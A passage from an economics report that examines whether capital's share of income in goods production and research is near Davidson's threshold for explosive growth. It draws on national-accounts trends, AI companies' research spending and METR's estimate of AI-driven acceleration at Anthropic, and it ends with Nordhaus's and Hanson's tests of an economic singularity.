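There is also little sign that AI has replaced enough workers to matter. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. Karabarbounis told Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that AI could already be lowering labour's share less visibly, by doing some of the work of highly paid people, who then find jobs at lower salaries. If so, the share could fall while employment held steady.

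### Automated industries in a stable total

Capital's share varies far more between industries than it has over time. Karabarbounis gives US averages for 1987 to 2021 in which everything except labour took about 71 percent of income in utilities, 57 percent in information, 44 percent in manufacturing and 11 percent in health care. The share in utilities has been close to 75 percent for decades, but their growth has not accelerated because they do not produce their own capital. The threshold applies to an economy that does, so a high share in one industry is little evidence that the threshold has been met.

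Even a large change in one industry makes little difference to the national share. Labour's share in American manufacturing was 11.6 points lower in 2005–2021 than in 1987–2003. Manufacturing is about 14 percent of the economy, so the drop lowered labour's national share by only 1.6 points.

Because of Baumol's cost disease, automation can also shrink the automated industry's share of the economy. Suppose that manufacturing is 25 percent of an economy, with a capital share of 40 percent, and that capital's share everywhere else is 38 percent. The national share is then 38.5 percent. Machines take over more of the factory work, raising capital's share there to 60 percent, but goods become so cheap that manufacturing falls to 12 percent of the economy. The national share rises only to 40.6 percent. If machines then did all the factory work and manufacturing fell to 5 percent of the economy,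 the national share would be 41.1 percent.

In the American data since 1987, however, this shift between industries has offset little of the fall in labour's share. Karabarbounis separated the fall into changes within industries and movement of activity between them, and found that changes within industries account for roughly all of it. If automated industries had shrunk on a large scale relative to labour-intensive ones, the movement between industries would have raised labour's share noticeably. The same process may still be happening inside industries, as automated tasks become a smaller part of each company's costs, but these data are too coarse to show it.

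In earlier decades, a fall in capital's share in services masked a rise elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues find that the share fell substantially in services such as education and health between 1950 and 1980, and has been stable or rising slightly since 1990. Since about 2000, capital's share has risen in many other industries, including construction, chemicals, telecommunications and retail trade. An increase this broad is consistent with automation, but also with rising markups and weaker unions.

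Car making should be the clearest test because it has bought far more robots than any other industry. In 2014 it bought more than 56 percent of all new industrial robots, while computers and electronics, the next largest buyer, bought under 12 percent. In transport equipment, which also includes ships and aircraft in the European data, capital's share has risen in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but has fallen in Italy and Britain since 1995. By 2014 the share was above 50 percent in the United States and around 20 percent in Britain, although manufacturers in both countries could buy the same robots.

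Aghion and colleagues found little correlation across American industries between the number of robots added from 2004 to 2014 and the change in capital's share. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic relationship across several countries from 1993 to 2007, although industries that adopted robots raised output per worker. Robots were still a small part of total capital then, so changes in market power or union strength could easily have outweighed their effect. A much larger wave of automation might clearly affect capital's share, but the share has been a poor measure of automation on the scale of the last few decades, even in the industry that automated most.

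## Research budgets: capital's share in producing knowledge

Davidson assumed that capital matters as much in research as in making goods, so he set both α (for goods) and β (for research) at 0.4. Equipment's share of a laboratory's spending should be close to β, but in most fields it is well below 40 percent.

### What laboratories spend on equipment

The most detailed figures come from American universities. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used a 2020 National Science Foundation survey to divide each field's spending on equipment and software by its total research spending. In most fields, the share was between 3 and 20 percent. It was 14 percent in chemistry, 15 percent in physics and in materials science, and 7 to 11 percent in the branches of engineering. The average for science and engineering was about 6 percent. These figures leave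 out laboratory buildings, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

The available evidence doesn't point to a capital share of 40 percent in corporate research either, though companies might use more equipment than universities do. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of Belgian firms by Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues, who fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to the firms' research and found a capital share below 15 percent.

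*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the national accounts to estimate capital's share in American research businesses. In the industry that sells scientific research and development, employees' pay takes about 80 percent of value added, which leaves 20 percent for capital. The same method gives capital about 45 percent in the economy as a whole, so the method alone doesn't explain the low figure for research. Douglas and Verstyuk say that 20 percent could be an upper limit, because it also pays for other inputs such as energy.

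Douglas and Verstyuk then tested an exponent of 0.2 against five decades of AI research. Computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. An exponent of 0.2 on computing power would produce that ratio. Scores on AI benchmarks have grown much faster than papers and patents, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI research has been using a growing fraction of all computing power, a trend their data do not capture. But capital may also matter more in modern AI than it did in 1980s AI research.

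### A lower β moves the threshold

A reasonable range for β outside AI is therefore about 0.05 to 0.2. With φ at −2 and η at 1, growth accelerates without limit only if α exceeds 1 − β/3:

| β | α must exceed | Loop gain today, with α at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 97% | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 95% | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 93% | 0.11 |
| 0.40 (Davidson) | 87% | 0.22 |

So correcting β cuts Davidson's loop gain by at least half and may make the threshold impossible to reach. Land's 5 percent share limits α to 95 percent, so with β at 0.1, growth would not accelerate without limit even if machines did all the work outside research.

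Growth in such an economy would still be extraordinary. With α at 0.95, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology grows at a steady rate h and the number of researchers at rate n, the knowledge equation requires

3h = 0.1 × 20h + 0.9n, so h = 0.9n

If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 0.9 percent and output grows by 18 percent each year. The economy would then double about every four years, though that falls short of Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

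The correction matters less if the two shares rise together. Suppose machines take over tasks in factories and laboratories at the same pace, adding the same number of percentage points to α and β. If both shares start at 0.4, each has to rise by 35 points to reach the threshold; if β starts at 0.1 instead, each has to rise by 42.5 points. With φ at −2, a point of α counts three times as much as a point of β, so an error in measuring the research share matters less than an equal error in the goods share.

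Cheaper equipment probably won't raise β by itself. Growiec and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution in research is below 1. If so, equipment's share of the budget falls when its price falls. β would rise a long way only if machines took over work that researchers do now.

### Deep learning needs more capital

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for such a change in deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies modern AI. They studied 136 computer vision experiments published between 2012 and 2021. Some of the systems identified what was in a picture, and others located objects.

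The paper measures each experiment's improvement over the baseline models other researchers were using at the time. The measure counts both the rise in accuracy and the fall in errors. A system that gets 84 percent of pictures right instead of 80 percent raises accuracy by a twentieth but removes a fifth of the errors, so most of its measured progress comes from the fall in errors.

They then estimated how this progress depended on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the research team. They compared experiments from the same year, when everyone could draw on roughly the same earlier ideas. They scored the teams with a neural network trained on 49,251 papers to predict citations and journal rank from the authors' records.

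With both tasks combined, doubling the computing power raised the rate of progress by 11 to 13 percent, and doubling the team's score raised it by 21 to 23 percent. The corresponding exponents are about 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power and 0.28 to 0.30 for people. A laboratory that wanted the most progress for its money would therefore spend a little over a third of its budget on computing. Across all the estimates, for the two tasks separately and together, this share ranges from 29 to 44 percent.

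This share is several times that in most other sciences and close to Davidson's 40 percent. The estimate may not carry over to fields where data are scarce, because computer vision had millions of labelled pictures. It also counts only each model's final training run, not the trial runs before it. But Besiroglu and colleagues find an elasticity of substitution very close to 1 between computing power and people in these experiments, so budget shares can at least be used in the Cobb-Douglas condition.

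### Why 20 percent and 75 percent do not conflict

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, productivity would grow faster than it usually has in the United States if capital took 20 percent or more of research spending. This threshold isn't directly comparable with Davidson's far higher one of 75 percent, because it concerns the rate of steady growth, while Davidson's marks the point at which growth starts to accelerate without limit.

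In their model, long-run productivity growth is

n × (β + λ) / (1 − φ − β)

where λ is the exponent on researchers. They set φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.4. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, the formula reproduces their published results:

| Capital's share of research spending | β | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.03 | 0.9% a year |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 37% | 0.23 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 8% |
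| 56% | 0.50 | No steady rate |

(β is smaller than capital's share of spending here because the two exponents add up to less than 1.)

American productivity grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1948 to 2021, so a capital share of 20 percent raises growth to just above its usual rate and keeps it there. Growth becomes explosive only when the denominator falls to zero, at a share of 56 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that β + φ is below 1.

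The capital share in goods production does not affect this limit, because technology in the model makes only workers more productive. This means η equals 1−α, so the two cancel out of the threshold condition, leaving β > 1−φ. The limit is lower than Davidson's 75 percent because research gets harder much more slowly under this model's assumptions than under his.

Their main prediction is that productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision. The direction is right, but the size depends on generous assumptions. They raise capital's exponent but keep the exponent on researchers at 0.4, although they estimate it at about 0.3 for computer vision. With their estimates of both exponents, the same formula gives only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The result also depends on their value of φ. In Davidson's version of the model,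 with φ at −2 and α at 0.4, raising β from 0.06 to 0.37 would increase long-run growth by about a fifth.

### Inside the AI companies

The vision experiments suggest how much an AI laboratory should spend on computing, and the published accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show roughly how much a leading one spends. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. But the $7.33 billion includes the cost of running Claude for customers, which is production rather than research.

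Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the two for the first half of 2026, using the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Adding the operating loss of $693 million, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports, to revenue gives total costs of about $17 billion:

| First half of 2026 | Billion dollars |
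|---|---|
| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | 5.9 |
| Computing for paying customers | 2.4 |
| Computing for free users (at most) | 0.6 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 3.1 |
| Everything else, including all staff | 4.9 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, and it covers salespeople, lawyers and office rent as well as researchers. Even if all of it were research spending, computing would make up 55 percent of the research budget. If half of it were, computing's share would be 71 percent. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least 60 percent, so the share shows no sign of rising, although spending on research computing grew fivefold in that year.

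OpenAI's filing is still confidential, but older estimates suggest the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which attributed about a third of the cost of training leading models to researchers' salaries. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest for experiments and other development work. Most of this computing is therefore an input to research rather than a cost of manufacturing a finished model.

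AI companies thus have a β of roughly 0.55 to 0.7, several times higher than in ordinary research. If every laboratory spent its money this way, the threshold for α would fall to about 80 percent, which is still twice α's present level.

Computing's share could rise further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, nearly six times what the company was spending on all computing in early 2026. Unless payroll grows as fast, or customers use most of the new capacity, computing will take a larger share of the research budget. Anthropic seems to intend this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a business plan built around AI systems that improve their own successors.

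### How spending shares enter the returns to research

Cunningham and colleagues use the same link between budget shares and exponents to measure how fast research effort grows. They average the growth rates of staff and computing, weighting each by its share of the laboratory's spending. These shares reflect what the laboratory believes helps its research, and it may be wrong.

The split of research budgets between staff and computing affects estimates of the returns to software research, which are the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Suppose that each year efficiency triples, staff double and computing grows 3.3-fold, all within the ranges that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The returns are 1.4 if staff take 80 percent of the budget, as in an ordinary research business, but only 1.1 if they take a third. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their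 own calculation that efficiency, staff and computing all triple, so the returns are exactly 1 however the budget is split.

AI companies now use some of their computing to run AI systems that write code and carry out experiments. The share of the research budget spent on running these systems is a more informative spending share, but also the one about which least is known. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates in which one more point on the index of AI capabilities increases research effort by these systems about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of them. Multiplying that percentage by the systems' share of the research budget gives the effect of one more point on total research effort.

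Self-sustaining acceleration requires 15 percent per point. To reach that, AI researchers would have to make up half of the research budget if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 percent more.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share and ask companies to publish it. OpenAI has revealed only how fast the share is changing. In July 2026 the company reported that the fraction of its research computing used for coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The fraction must therefore have started at 1 percent or less, and by July it could have been anywhere from a trivial amount to nearly all of the company's research computing.

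### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Spending more on machines does not guarantee faster research. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's staff saw headcounts and spending on AI agents over time, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial grounds and because the details could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

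METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes most of the present speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

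The estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

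*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports much larger gains: employees who use Anthropic's best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People tend to exaggerate in such surveys, but budget shares explain part of the gap. If research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of staff and computing, and staff take a third of the budget, making them 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, because the computing available for experiments stays the same.

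The employees' figure had doubled within a few months, which gives a rough way to update Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that research productivity rises 9 percent per index point. If the doubling were real and applied to all research, the gain per point would reach the required 15 percent as long as the newer model was less than five points ahead of the older one. If it applied only to staff who account for a third of the budget, the newer model would have to be less than two points ahead. The surveys are too imprecise to decide between these cases, but they make it harder to rely on the 9 percent figure, which is based on data from the spring.

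METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its view changed several times as it received more information. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

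A doubling of the pace at one company is not yet evidence that growth will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a lasting acceleration might not show up in growth statistics, because improving AI software mainly requires narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a measurable target, while most of the economy needs broader ones. The narrow abilities could improve faster while the broad ones improve at their old pace. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are closer to the narrow kind.

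### AI research as a part of all research

The high capital share at AI companies matters for the threshold only in proportion to their size. American companies invested about $1.1 trillion, or 5 percent of GDP, in software, research and similar products in 2019, according to Karabarbounis. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends between $12 billion and $22 billion a year on research. That is 1 to 2 percent of the 2019 total, and a smaller share of today's.

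Suppose AI companies together do 10 percent of research, and capital's share is 60 percent in their research and 15 percent in the rest. The overall share, β, is then 19.5 percent. AI companies would have raised it by only 4.5 points, and α would still have to exceed 93 percent.

Capital's share of research spending could rise quickly. If AI companies' research spending grew fivefold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on research computing did, and other research spending stayed flat, their share of the total would rise from 10 to 36 percent. The overall capital share would then be about 31 percent, not far below Davidson's 40 percent. His value for β may therefore be a better estimate for the near future than for 2021.

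Other laboratories have shown little sign of such a shift so far. Equipment and software made up roughly 4 percent of American universities' research spending throughout the 2010s, as deep learning spread through the sciences. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that detailed data on this spread were lacking.

Official figures could also miss a rise in capital's share of research when it comes. A laboratory that rents computing power or subscribes to an AI system is buying a service rather than equipment, so the spending does not count towards the universities' 4 percent. The 20 percent that Douglas and Verstyuk derive from the national accounts has the same weakness, because statisticians subtract purchased services before they divide value added between labour and capital. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its chips, so much of what it pays for research computing is recorded as capital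 income at companies such as Amazon and Google, where it looks like a rise in α instead of β.

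## What the trends imply for 2050 and 2100

Capital's share is far below 75 percent in both goods and research, so the timing depends on how fast the two shares rise. Davidson thought that on current trends they were unlikely to pass 75 percent in the next couple of decades but could do so by the end of the century. The test therefore lowered his probability of transformative AI mainly for the next 20 years. The only trend he gives, in a footnote, is a 5 percent rise in the capital share in 20 years.

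He must mean percentage points. If the share had grown by 5 percent of its own size, it would have gone from 38.1 to 40 percent, less than 2 points. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reproduces the Penn World Table's annual American figures for 1950 to 2023 in *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*. If capital receives everything that labour doesn't, its share rose from 36.0 percent in 2001 to 40.6 percent in 2021, or 4.6 points.

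### Davidson's trend, carried forward

Five points in 20 years is a quarter of a point a year. Starting from 40 percent in 2021:

Share in 2100 = 40 + 79 × 0.25 = about 60 percent

Years until 75 percent = (75 − 40) / 0.25 = 140, which gives 2161

A straight line can't be right forever, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens near the top. On this curve, the ratio of capital's share to the remaining share grows at a constant percentage rate. That ratio rose 24 percent in 20 years, from 35/65 to 40/60. At that rate, capital's share would be 61 percent in 2100 and would reach the required 75 percent in 2162, nearly the same results as the straight line gives.

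These dates are hard to reconcile with "by the end of the century". To reach 75 percent by 2100, the capital share would have to rise by 8.9 points every 20 years, almost twice Davidson's pace. The fastest 20-year rise since 1950 in the Penn World Table was 5.4 points, from 2002 to 2022.

The verdict would also hold if the threshold were lower. At Davidson's pace, each percentage point off the threshold brings the crossing forward by four years, so a threshold of 60 percent would be crossed in about 2100. That threshold requires φ to be about −0.5, which is within the range of disagreement about how fast research gets harder, but Davidson uses −2. Most likely he meant only that a lot could change in 80 years, and wasn't extrapolating to 2100.

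The other half of his verdict is much safer. Crossing by 2041 would have taken 35 points in 20 years, seven times the trend.

### Newer figures

The latest American data give somewhat earlier dates, and the world data give absurdly late ones. In this table, research has the same capital share as goods production, as Davidson assumed:

| Trend used | Latest share | Points per 20 years | 2050 | 2100 | Reaches 75% |
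|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's figures | 40% (2021) | 5.0 | 47% | 60% | 2161 |
| US, whole economy, 2003–2023 | 43% | 5.3 | 50% | 64% | 2142 |
| US, private business outside farming, 2004–2024 | 42% | 6.8 | 51% | 68% | 2122 |
| US, headline series, end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 42% | 9.8 | 53% | 78% | 2094 |
| World, 2004–2024 | 48% | 1.6 | 50% | 54% | 2365 |
| World, 2015–2025 | 47% | 0.8 | 48% | 50% | 2715 |

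The third row comes from FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, where labour's share drops from 65.1 to 58.3 percent in 20 years.

Only the fourth row meets Davidson's deadline. It combines the 42 percent estimated earlier for late 2026 with the recent pace of the headline labour share. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index of that share fell from 99.6 at the end of 2019 to 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the latest share at 53.0 percent, so the fall is about 3.3 percentage points in less than seven years.

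That is a short period, and the result depends on where it begins. Starting from the third quarter of 2019 instead of the fourth moves the crossing from 2094 to 2105, and starting from the first quarter moves it to 2084. A third of the fall happened in the last three quarters.

This pace may also partly reflect the business cycle. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, compares the recent fall with earlier cycles. Before 2000, labour's share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery, and rose again later in the expansion. The years since the pandemic look like the first two stages of that pattern. But the late rise was weak after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so a rebound isn't assured. The study finds little evidence that the share will now behave differently from past episodes, which makes the 20-year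 trends a better guide than the last seven years.

The world figures matter because Davidson defines explosive growth by world output. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) puts labour's share of world output at 53.0 percent in 2015 and 52.6 percent in 2025. The share fell most sharply in 2023, when prices rose faster than wages, and has since begun to recover. Over 20 years, the ILO estimates a fall of 1.6 points. Using the ten-year trend instead of the 20-year one moves the crossing by 350 years, so the world share has too little trend to extrapolate. Countries at the frontier could cross long before the world average does.

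### Separate paths for goods and research

Capital's share is actually much lower in research than in goods production. With φ at −2, growth accelerates without limit once 3α + β is greater than 3. There is no good trend for β, because equipment's share was flat at American universities in the 2010s while computing now dominates research budgets at AI companies. The paths for β below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how much it matters:

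| Paths from 2026 | α and β in 2050 | α and β in 2100 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| α starts at 40% and rises 5 points per 20 years; β stays at 10% | 46%, 10% | 59%, 10% | Never |
| Same α; β starts at 10% and rises equally fast | 46%, 16% | 59%, 29% | 2196 |
| α starts at 31% and rises 3.2 points per 20 years; β starts at 10% and rises equally fast | 35%, 14% | 43%, 22% | 2334 |
| α starts at 40% and rises 5 points per 20 years; machines do all research by 2050 | 46%, 100% | 59%, 100% | 2133 |
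| α starts at 42% and rises 9.8 points per 20 years; all laboratories spend like AI companies by 2050 | 53%, 60% | 78%, 60% | 2104 |
| Same α; machines do all research by 2050 | 53%, 100% | 78%, 100% | 2077 |

The first path never crosses because α would have to exceed the 95 percent that land's share allows.

The third path corrects α for a 6 percent markup and counts only the part of the rise in capital's share that markups don't explain. It may be the most faithful reading of the national accounts, and on this path the crossing is three centuries away.

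The fourth path, with its crossing in 2133, isn't a believable forecast, because automated research would probably speed up the automation of everything else. It illustrates the error of letting one share respond to AI while extrapolating the other from the past.

### From the crossing to 30 percent growth

Growth would pass 30 percent a year only some time after the shares crossed the threshold. If the lag is 30 years, in line with the few decades Davidson expects, his trend gives explosive growth around 2190. For growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100, the shares would have to cross by about 2070. That would require them to rise 14 points every 20 years, nearly three times his trend.

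The lag could be longer if the shares cross 75 percent slowly. If they rise 5 percentage points every 20 years, they would be at only 80 percent two decades after the crossing, and growth still accelerates slowly at that level. Extrapolating the trends does not narrow this uncertainty about the lag.

### How earlier forecasts would have done

We can test the method by pretending to use it in the past. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* goes back to 1929 and gives employees' pay as a percentage of all income produced in the United States. The rest includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so it overstates capital's share, but it is the only series here that lets a forecaster in 1950 look back 20 years. Suppose that forecasters in 1950, 1980 and 2000 each extended the trend of the previous 20 years:

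| Forecast made in | Share not paid to employees | Change over previous 20 years | Forecast for 2024 | Actual in 2024 | Forecast date for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 47.0% | −2.1 points | 39.2% | 48.1% | Never |
| 1980 | 42.3% | −2.3 points | 37.2% | 48.1% | Never |
| 2000 | 43.4% | +1.1 points | 44.7% | 48.1% | 2575 |

The first two forecasters get even the direction wrong, partly because people were leaving farms and family shops for paid jobs, which raised employees' share without any change in how much machines contributed. Still, a forecaster in 1950 who assumed a constant share would have missed the 2024 figure by about 1 point instead of 9. The same method applied in 2024 gives 2198.

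Extrapolating the other series gives no better forecasts. A forecaster using Penn World Table data in 1980 would have expected the crossing in 2584. In 2000 the forecast would have been that it would never happen, because capital's share had fallen over the previous 20 years. In 2023 the forecast would have been 2142. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline labour share fell only from 63.5 to 63.2 percent between 1980 and 2000. Extending that trend gives 62.7 percent for 2026, which is almost 10 points too high.

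Over shorter periods the errors are much smaller. Across the three forecasts in the table and the two from the Penn World Table, the errors after exactly 20 years range from 1 to 4.4 points, while the gap to 75 percent is more than 30 points. No error of the size seen since 1950 would close that gap, so Davidson was right to treat a crossing within 20 years as unlikely at current trends. A date like 2161 is very unreliable, since a modest change in slope moves it by centuries.

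This record also weakens the case for treating the 2161 date as evidence against transformative AI later this century. Davidson didn't treat it that way, though he would have had to if he had taken the arithmetic literally. His conclusion makes sense only if we can trust the trend somewhat over 20 years and very little over 80.

### Hanson's century and a half

The economist Robin Hanson had already reached a similar date without using capital shares. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated that fast growth might begin in "roughly another century and a half", which would be around 2150.

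In his model, capital means anything that helps make what people want, including skills. Some of it makes consumer goods and the rest makes more capital. While good investments are scarce, people's impatience keeps the rate of return near 5 percent a year, and better technology mostly leads them to invest a larger fraction. Once that fraction nears its upper limit, extra investment opportunities raise the rate of return instead, and growth can become very fast.

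He infers the fraction from historical growth rates:

Savings fraction = (growth of consumption per person + population growth) / rate of return

Here he counts savings relative to the part of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. For 1995 the formula gives (2.0 + 1.4) / 5.0, or 68 percent. His figures for earlier dates are 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825 and 50 percent in 1905. Since 1825 the fraction has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 100 percent near 2150.

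This does not confirm 2161, because both dates come from drawing a straight line through a slow-moving ratio. Hanson's line rests on four points, and he calls the first very crude. His ratio also depends on population growth. If that slowed to 1 percent a year and nothing else changed, the savings fraction would drop from 68 to 60 percent, and the crossing would come about 40 years later.

Hanson's argument about what could bring the date forward has held up better. He thought a single technology was unlikely to do it, because people start the best available projects first. To raise the return on all investment, a technology would have to improve even the worst project that still gets funded, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Cheap electricity generation wouldn't be enough, since customers pay mostly for delivery. He judged that no technology had yet met this condition.

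AI that could do any job would be a strong candidate. Hanson later modelled that case, in work from 2001 that Davidson cites. In his model, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year when computers whose productivity doubles every two years replace all workers. The date would then depend on when such machines arrive, which we can't infer from a 250-year trend in saving.

### A trend from before capable AI

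The Penn World Table figures end in 2023, and the rise they show came from some mixture of markups, cheaper equipment and older kinds of automation. Extending that trend to 2100 assumes that AI will affect capital's share about as much as those causes did. This assumption is a problem for every date in this section, because the test was supposed to help decide whether AI will have a much larger effect.

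A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. It assumes a Cobb-Douglas economy in which labour's share equals the fraction of tasks that people do, starting at 58 percent in both goods and research. If machines take over 3 percent of the remaining human work each year from 2030, labour's share falls to 25 percent by 2058. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 25 percent by 2038. Davidson's trend corresponds to about 0.4 percent a year. The national accounts up to 2029 would look the same in all three cases, because the difference begins only when the machines become good and cheap enough to use.

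Davidson gives only about a 25 percent chance that income per person at the frontier will keep growing at roughly 2 percent a year until 2100, although it has done so for about 150 years. The trend in capital's share is far less steady. The share has risen for only about 25 years, and it fell slightly over the 20 years before that.

The break could also come late, or not at all. Companies may find that AI helps their staff more than it replaces them, or competition may reduce the profits that have recently raised capital's income. In either case, capital's share could stay near 40 percent for decades, as it did for most of the last century, and the crossing date projected from the trend would be too early.

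## Sets of indicators: Nordhaus's six tests and the Stanford tracker

Capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, so a forecaster who watches it alone can easily be misled. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, asked what else should change if better computing were making growth accelerate. He built a model of that process, worked out its predictions for several statistics, and compared them with the data.

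### Acceleration from steady progress

The model combines workers with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. In the simulation that Hanson quotes in *Failed Singularity Model*, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 1.25, the number of workers is constant, and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth accelerates although the pace of innovation never changes. With a constant workforce,

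growth of output = capital's share × (10% + growth of capital)

Because σ is above 1, capital's share rises as effective capital accumulates, so the same 10 percent improvement adds more to growth each year.

The table uses a simplified version in which information capital is the only capital. Its starting values are illustrative, not Nordhaus's own. Capital initially receives 10 percent of income, 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, and people save a constant fraction of output, which at first is just enough for capital to keep pace.

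| Year | Capital's share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 36 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 74 | 40% | 5.8% |
| 87 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 114 | 75% | 20% |
| 123 | 84% | 30% |

The growth rate takes 36 years to rise by its first 1.3 percentage points, but only nine years to go from 20 to 30 percent, so an economy like this would look ordinary for decades.

### Six predictions and the data

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the six predictions from the published paper. The table sets them against what Nordhaus and others have found:

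| Prediction | Data | Match? | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Best estimates are below 1 | No | None |
| Productivity growth rises | It was slowing | No | None |
| Capital's share rises towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Yes | In roughly 100 years |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital was slowly falling relative to output | No | None |
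| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Yes | In more than 100 years |
| Productivity gains that the national accounts miss get larger | No regular estimates | Unclear | None |

The 2015 version had a slightly different list. In it, Nordhaus also tested whether capital goods were getting much cheaper, and found that outside computing their prices were falling only slowly. Hanson counts four of that version's six predictions as having the wrong sign, not counting the low estimates of σ.

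The capital-share test is the most directly relevant to Davidson's 75 percent threshold. At half a percentage point a year, a share of 40 percent would take 120 years to reach 100 percent, which is consistent with Nordhaus's figure of roughly a century. This pace is twice the one in Davidson's footnote and would raise the share from 40 percent in 2021 to 75 percent in 2091. Davidson knew of these tests, so Nordhaus's pace may be why he thought the share could cross the threshold by the end of the century, even though his own trend is too slow for that.

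However, straight-line projections are inaccurate in Nordhaus's model. In the simplified version above, the share rises by about half a percentage point a year between 20 and 40 percent, then by nearly 0.9 points a year between 40 and 75 percent. A projection made at 40 percent using the earlier pace would put the 75 percent crossing 70 years away, although the model reaches it in 40 years.

That may not be a reason to bring the date forward, because the same model has output growing by almost 6 percent a year when capital's share is 40 percent, and American growth is far slower. Part of the mismatch arises because the simplified version leaves out buildings and ordinary machines, which make up most real capital. Still, if computers were replacing workers in the way Nordhaus describes, growth should have picked up at least a little as the share rose. It didn't, so the rise probably has other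 causes, such as higher markups. We couldn't have learned this from the capital share alone, which is the main advantage of using several tests.

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. The two predictions that match the data suggest that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20 percent a year.

### Objections to the tests

Hanson replied that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. He praised it as a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better. A failed test is evidence against acceleration only if acceleration would produce the predicted sign, which is doubtful for two of the six tests.

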